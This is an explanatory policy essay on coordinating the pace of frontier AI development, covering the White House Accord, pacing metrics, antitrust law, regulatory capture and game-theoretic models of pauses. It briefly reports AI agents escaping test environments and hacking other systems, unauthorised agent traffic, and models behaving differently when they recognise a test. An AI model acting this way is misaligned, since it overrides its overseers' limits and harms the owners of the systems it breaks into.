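On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which now appears in the government's list as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text has four layers:

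- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also set no limit on the pace of development, so Gan expects the race to continue as before.

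Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start and "an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). An agreement that every party must sign can require no more than the least willing party will accept. These six disagreed about how large the risks were, but they could all support auditing.

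The companies' promises had no dates for nine weeks. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, and the White House published a timetable. Stan lists two items besides the deadlines for safety teams, auditors and minimum control standards: by 31 December each company is to announce a plan for its technical controls, and by 31 January it should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that missing a date carries no penalty.

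A common date helps even without a penalty. If all six hire auditors in the same month, none has to spend the money first without knowing whether the others will follow. Outsiders can also see who is late, as they could with the Seoul policies.

The Accord does less to build confidence between rivals. Auditors report to a committee of the audited company's board, so a competitor may learn only that an auditor exists. In the nuclear industry, chief executives saw how their plants compared with everyone else's. The AI companies could arrange something similar at their regular meetings, but the Accord doesn't require it.

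The recent incidents clearly shaped the text, under which companies are to make sure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed such cases. The midterm elections were five weeks away, which gave both the president and the companies a reason to be seen acting. They might also have hoped that a voluntary accord would weaken the case for a law. But the deadlines came a month after the vote, so the election cannot be the only reason for the accord.

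### Anthropic's release pause

Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported the decision the same day in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is the clearest case in this period of a company accepting a disadvantage on its own.

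Holding back a model may hurt a company less than it appears to. The company can still use the model internally, including to develop the next one, so it loses sales but keeps much of its technical lead. Rivals also cannot study the model. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the pause lengthens the lag between developing a capability and deploying it. This protects the public from the unreleased model but makes the company's progress harder for others to see. Evaluators embedded in the company would offset some of that secrecy.

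Amodei does not favour pausing development itself, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He relies on a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the rest. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

Such recruits would work like a guarantee to a lone adopter, lowering the adoption threshold but leaving the prisoner's dilemma in place. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause, which shows that pressure between companies can weaken safety commitments as well as strengthen them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that stays near the front to influence others also makes them race faster. Amodei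 accepts that there is a tension, because the method works best for the leading company and being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The essay also outlined a law with five elements, from risk assessments to pacing. Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October would instead have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was unsure whether passing it would be better than passing nothing. Anthropic may have changed its mind in between, or the draft may have been an opening offer to legislators.

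### How to measure a speed limit

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal for an agreement on limits. Constantin reports that the limits would change as knowledge improved.

Such an agreement needs a number that every company can measure in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word an average probability (geometric mean) of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, and a coordinator could use it before anyone knew what a new model could do in practice.

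Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. This can make it much better at hacking or research without improving how well it predicts text, so a company could stay below the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

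The tanker rules worked because separate ballast tanks were easy to see and closely tied to the pollution they prevented. Perplexity is relatively easy to check but less closely tied to harm. Tests of dangerous skills are closer to the harm but harder to standardise, and a model may perform differently when it recognises a test. Companies might also favour whichever measure restricted them least, although there is no evidence in this exchange that either did.

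By early December both companies had nevertheless voluntarily released comparable data about their models' progress. They had not agreed on a limit, a date or a judge. An agreement on the speed of development would also raise antitrust problems that exchanging data may avoid.

### Agreements between countries

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even full compliance would leave out several of the most important developers.

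The two leading states did take one step together. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which came out of a Chinese state visit in September. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI that same month. A hotline is consistent with that position because it doesn't require either country to slow down.

A hotline between the American and Chinese governments deals with a problem of pure coordination. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, both governments would want China to know that nobody had ordered the attack. Only a state that had ordered an attack would be tempted to send a false report. But governments use a hotline to report incidents that have already happened, and neither side can use it to check how quickly or carefully the other is developing AI.

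### Laws with penalties

The European Union has the strongest coordinator so far. Its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The European Commission could not yet fine anyone, so the companies that signed did so because they expected enforcement later, valued having one clear set of rules, or both.

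Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. It might still gain more than that by releasing a model months before a stricter rival, and then the threat of losing European customers would matter more than the fine. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers test environments.

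The United States has no federal equivalent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

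The same companies faced different coordinators for different kinds of conduct, which allows some comparison. Nobody was in charge of pace, and none of the leading companies is known to have slowed its research for its rivals' sake. Anthropic's pause covers only releases. Where a coordinator merely announced a standard, companies published policies and hired evaluators, but they often fell short where compliance was burdensome or hard to see. Most of the leading companies signed the code of practice, which had European law behind it, but a company with strong objections did not. These differences do not isolate the coordinator's effect, because slowing research is a much greater sacrifice than publishing a policy. Compliance might have followed much the same order if all three kinds of conduct had been under the same coordinator.

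The Commission, the strong coordinator, has not finished a case either. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission learned of these incidents because the companies reported them. It will have to be careful not to impose a fine that seems to punish the reporting, because that would discourage other developers from coming forward.

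## Legal and institutional objections to a coordinator

A body strong enough to hold AI companies to a strict standard could do harm. It might break competition law, favor the companies that helped design it, or bind everyone to a mistaken rule. Critics also doubt that rivals could agree on such a body, or that it could restrain developers in other countries.

### Antitrust law

Competition law stops rivals from agreeing to compete less, which is what companies do when they agree to slow down together. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harm (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). But they treat agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output as illegal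 per se, and normally condemn them without considering any justification.

Courts would usually judge a testing standard under the rule of reason. A 1993 law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires them to apply that rule to joint research ventures and to bodies that develop standards. Ventures and bodies that notify the government can also limit their liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages usual in antitrust cases. The act excludes agreements that restrict what the members supply, so Felstead doubts that it covers a joint pause. The distinction between a testing standard and a pause is not perfectly sharp, since a required test that takes six months also delays a release.

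Felstead applies the law to Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing:

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Low | Each company decides alone, so there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | High | Rivals promise one another to limit output |
| Mutual auditor | Uncertain | Each company signs only with the auditor, but one company's failed test stops the others |
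| Required pausing | None | The companies are obeying a law |

The weakest and strongest versions are therefore lawful, and the legal risk is in the versions between them. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that make a pause work also help to prove that rivals made an agreement. Conditional commitments have the same problem, because each company's promise depends on its rivals' promises.

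Companies might argue that safety justifies the agreement. An association of engineers used this argument to defend a ban on its members competing on price, saying that such competition would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a monitored pause, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, which would turn a loss of $10 to each of 20 million subscribers into a $600 million claim.

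Subscribers brought such a case on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four customers sued the companies on behalf of all their paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this will make subscriptions worth less. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of agreeing with one another.

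*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They must still prove an agreement, which may be hard because none of the replies to Amodei set a limit on speed and Musk's was three words long. Even so, the case creates a problem for any informal coordinator. Public statements help rivals in a coordination game by giving them common knowledge of one another's views, but a plaintiff can use the same statements as evidence of a conspiracy.

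In the developers' table, if the legal risk of an agreement lowered each developer's payoff from mutual adoption from 10 to 9, the adoption threshold would rise from 5/8 to 5/7. If the risk lowered that payoff by more than 3, each developer would do better to stay low even if its rival adopted, and the coordination game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.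 The companies also approached Congress and federal regulators, and the administration dismissed their request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability avoids the antitrust problem because it makes carelessness more expensive for each company without requiring an agreement among them. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $200 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $10 billion. Liability therefore deters ordinary accidents better than it deters catastrophes.

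Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November symposium, also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from the agencies. For example, the Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say whether it would challenge the plan. One contributor warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a law.

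Guidance would not have prevented the subscribers' suit, however, because it does not bind private plaintiffs. Felstead favours a narrow law modelled on a 2015 act that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. A draft from the Law Reform Institute would extend this protection to information and assistance on the risks of advanced AI. Felstead also suggests amending the 1993 act to allow joint pauses when they are temporary, open to review and made in response to a specific danger.

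Antitrust law leaves companies fairly free to develop common tests. A binding agreement on speed is much riskier unless a law requires or permits it, and officials in Washington have shown little interest in permitting such an agreement.

### Capture by the companies

Companies that help write a rule can write it to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but describes his plan as a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic. For example, rivals would have to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

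Even a well-meant rule can protect large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $100 million spends half. Small companies may also have less influence over the rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed an unpublished federal framework for advanced models. Smaller laboratories worried that such frameworks would entrench the largest ones.

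A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. In the coordination game, every developer gains from the high standard, including the one that suggests it. A better sign of capture is that a rule burdens its author's rivals much more than its author. By that test, the evidence on Amodei's plan is mixed. Anthropic would find the testing rules easy to meet, but a speed limit could hurt Anthropic more than its rivals if they were allowed to catch up. A limit that preserved the current ranking would deserve more suspicion.

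Capture can also affect the people who check compliance. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn far less for similar work will eventually apply for those jobs, while those who earn as much will probably depend on the industry's investors. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Amodei's model is the supervisor inside a bank, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it.

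Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish an evaluator, who can look and warn, from a supervisor, who can also stop something. They propose a supervisor with these features:

- its money comes from a pooled fund, so no company pays its own supervisor;
- the company cannot dismiss the person who holds the power to stop it;
- concerns go to a named manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step;
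- a short public list states what the supervisor can stop, such as a very large training run or the release of a model above a stated capability level.

If six companies contribute equally to the fund, one that dislikes a finding can threaten to withhold only a sixth of the money. But all six may want lenient supervision, and then splitting the funding offers little protection. A levy set by law would be safer.

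Public regulators have failed too. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people, and Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 although the Swiss supervisor had worried about it for years and had used many of its powers. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and so have an interest in wider use of such reviews, but that does not affect these examples. Independent funding and the power to stop a company make capture harder, but a supervisor must also be willing to use its power, and it still depends on the company for information.

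### A common standard that is wrong

A coordinator can spread a mistake to every company, whereas a mistake may stay with one company if each follows its own safety methods. Suppose three companies are each about to build a model with the same hidden danger, and any one testing method has a 60% chance of detecting it. The table compares a common method with three methods that succeed or fail independently.

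| Arrangement | Chance that nobody detects the danger | Chance that at least one company stays unaware of it |
|---|---|---|
| One common method | 40% | 40% |
| Three methods, results kept secret | 6% | 78% |
| Three methods, results shared | 6% | 6% |

Three methods are much more likely than one to reveal the danger to at least one company. But if one careless release can cause a disaster, using different methods without sharing the results is worse than using a common method, because at least one company will probably miss the danger. Companies would do best to use several methods and share the results, which they might not do without a coordinator. Using several methods helps less if they have the same blind spots, which is likely in an industry whose researchers read the same papers and move between the same laboratories.

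A coordinator can require companies to test for a danger and report what they find without prescribing which test to use. It can also set a minimum standard that companies may exceed. These choices reduce the harm if the coordinator makes a mistake, but they also make it harder for companies to compare results and confirm that rivals are equally strict.

An outdated standard can persist for the same reason as a low one. If every company follows it and customers expect it, no company gains by switching alone. A coordinator can move everyone to a better standard if it notices the problem and has the power to act. An expiry date helps, because someone then has to justify renewing the standard. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should act early to build their capacity to regulate AI, because law adapts more slowly than technology and the chance for a proportionate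 response may pass before the risks are obvious.

A bad standard can also give false assurance. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made it harder to tell careless members from careful ones. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak minimum standard leads a developer to cut its own safety work. For AI, even a good review may come too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

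Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long each new model takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a company builds a model every four months, and one team needs six months to review each. After two years the company has built six models and the team has reviewed three. A certificate for the third model gives little information about the sixth. They want each company to state in advance which reviews it must complete before it takes the next step, but they do not claim that checking must always be faster than building.

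A limit on pace carries a greater risk of error than a testing requirement, because there is less agreement on what a pace limit should measure. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody develops a better one in time. This uncertainty is a good reason to test possible measures now, but a weak reason to have no limit, since doing nothing can also be a mistake.

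### Creating and trusting the coordinator

Rivals that cannot agree on a safety standard may not agree on a body to set one either. That body would also need oversight, as would whoever oversees it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that no checker can be the final one.

But creating a coordinator can be much easier than adopting the standard without one. In the coordination game, suppose a reliable coordinator raises each developer's payoff from 5 to 10. If it costs 4 to set up, either developer could pay the whole cost and still gain 1. If it costs 8, neither would pay alone, but each would gain 1 by paying half. Each can commit its half on the condition that it gets a refund if the other refuses, so neither risks its money, whereas a developer that adopts the high standard alone loses 5.

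Someone has to hold the money, but that requires less trust than judging an AI system, and a bank or a court can do it. The regress of needing another trusted party is harmless if each step requires less trust than the last, and it ends when the people involved reach an institution they already trust.

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma can have a reason to create a coordinator. Each would like the payoff of 12 from undercutting a strict rival, but a rule binding them both would give each 10 instead of the 5 they get when both undercut. They may therefore both vote for a rule that each would break if it could. Each would also like an exemption for itself, so they are likely to argue about the details. It helps to settle these before anyone knows who will be ahead.

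Creating the coordinator is therefore easier than adopting the standard without one when joining puts no party at risk, the coordinator costs little to set up, and the parties already trust an institution that can do the job. It is no easier when the parties distrust every candidate institution, or when the coordinator needs powers that one party fears more than the race.

American banks created a coordinator without waiting for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York clearing house, which supervised its members when the country had no central bank. If there were rumours about a bank, the clearing house inspected it and published the results, and it could suspend or expel a member that failed. Laws later took over this work. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar path for AI. A company would first publish who can stop its projects, which it can do alone. Next would come a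 contract whose limits on training and release take effect only when enough companies have signed. Legislation would follow.

They support this path with a list of fifty older safeguards, from referees to product recalls, and say nearly all of them began as a single rule. But they chose well-known examples, so the list shows that starting with a single rule can work but not how often it fails. Banks also had a strong reason to stay in the clearing house, whereas an AI company that leaves a safety agreement can still sell its products.

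Competing coordinators can also prevent adoption. Suppose two equally respected bodies announce different standards, and developers A and B each benefit from adopting a standard only if the other developer adopts the same one. If A thinks B is equally likely to follow either body, the chance of a match is at most 50%, below the 62.5% that A needs. Neither developer adopts either standard, although one body alone might have persuaded them both. Competition does less harm if one standard includes all the other's requirements, because a company that meets the stricter standard satisfies both bodies. A federal minimum that states may exceed works this way. But if companies can choose which body to satisfy, they may choose the most lenient.

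### Foreign developers and secret work

A national regulator can't fine a company that has no business in its country. If it slows domestic developers, foreign ones may overtake them, and the world may be no safer. A private contract binds only those who sign it, and a company might move its work abroad to escape.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from, and thieves would find less advanced models and algorithms to steal.

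Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, quantifies both arguments using a model with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. The leader can therefore pause for a year without losing first place.

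In the model, such a pause reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country reaches the final stage of development. A two-year joint pause reduces the chance to 7% under that assumption, but only to 79% if the other country's development remains dangerous until it also reaches that stage.

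Other national rules do much worse. In Gan's earlier model without foreign rivals, a common rule that limited capability research to 0.06% of computing power reduced the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. Under the same rule, a foreign follower overtakes the leader after about 14 months. If the leader has to stay ahead while keeping its capability research share constant, the best share is 2.5%, and the chance of a global catastrophe is 57%.

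Some rules raise the global risk. A ceiling on monthly risk reduces the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in the process, when systems are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up. These figures describe a chosen scenario and are not forecasts, but they show that a rule can look good in a national assessment and still be harmful once foreign developers respond.

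An international agreement avoids this problem but needs verification. Gan assumes that two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other pauses gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and falls back to 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time. If p is the chance of being caught in time, the countries have no reason to cheat when

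3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5,

or when p is at least 32%. Inspectors can therefore miss two thirds of breaches and still deter them.

The time available to catch a cheat shrinks as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing. It doubles every six months in the model, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to catch up. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more. The table shows what each country gets from the pause after paying for enough monitoring, compared with 1.00 from racing.

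| Months since the pause began | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts almost 32 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, it can't begin. Verified safety research in both countries extends the agreement to about 25 months by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and at the baseline monitoring cost no agreement would hold even at the start.

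Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, so the dates matter less than the direction of change. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the main scenario, a follower that cheats overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. But the monitoring cost leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which could make governments refuse inspection altogether.

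In the model, the time to catch up shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement that limited new chips and data centres as well as research could slow or stop the shrinking. Inspectors may also find data centres easier to count than experiments. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to admit each other's inspectors to missile sites, so deep distrust does not rule out verification. But an AI agreement would need checks that become stricter over time, or a date for restarting development before the checks become inadequate.

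### Which coordinators the objections affect

The objections apply to different kinds of coordinator, and avoiding one can make another more serious.

| Objection | Most serious for | Least serious for |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Rivals that privately agree to limit their speed | A body that develops tests, or a legal requirement |
| Capture | Evaluators whom the company pays and can dismiss | A supervisor with independent money and the power to stop a company |
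| Error | A single regulator that prescribes one method for everyone | A body that sets minimums and shares the results of several methods |
| Creating the coordinator | A new body with wide powers that every party must approve | An institution the parties already trust |
| Reach | A national limit on pace | An international agreement with inspections |

A law that requires companies to slow down removes the antitrust problem, but it doesn't bind companies abroad, and any mistake in it affects every company in the country. An international agreement can cover companies in more countries, but governments have to create it and keep paying for inspections. A public body that requires tests, lets companies use several methods and publishes the results faces milder versions of all five objections. However, it would have the least effect on how fast companies build the next system, which is the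 choice that most resembles a prisoner's dilemma.
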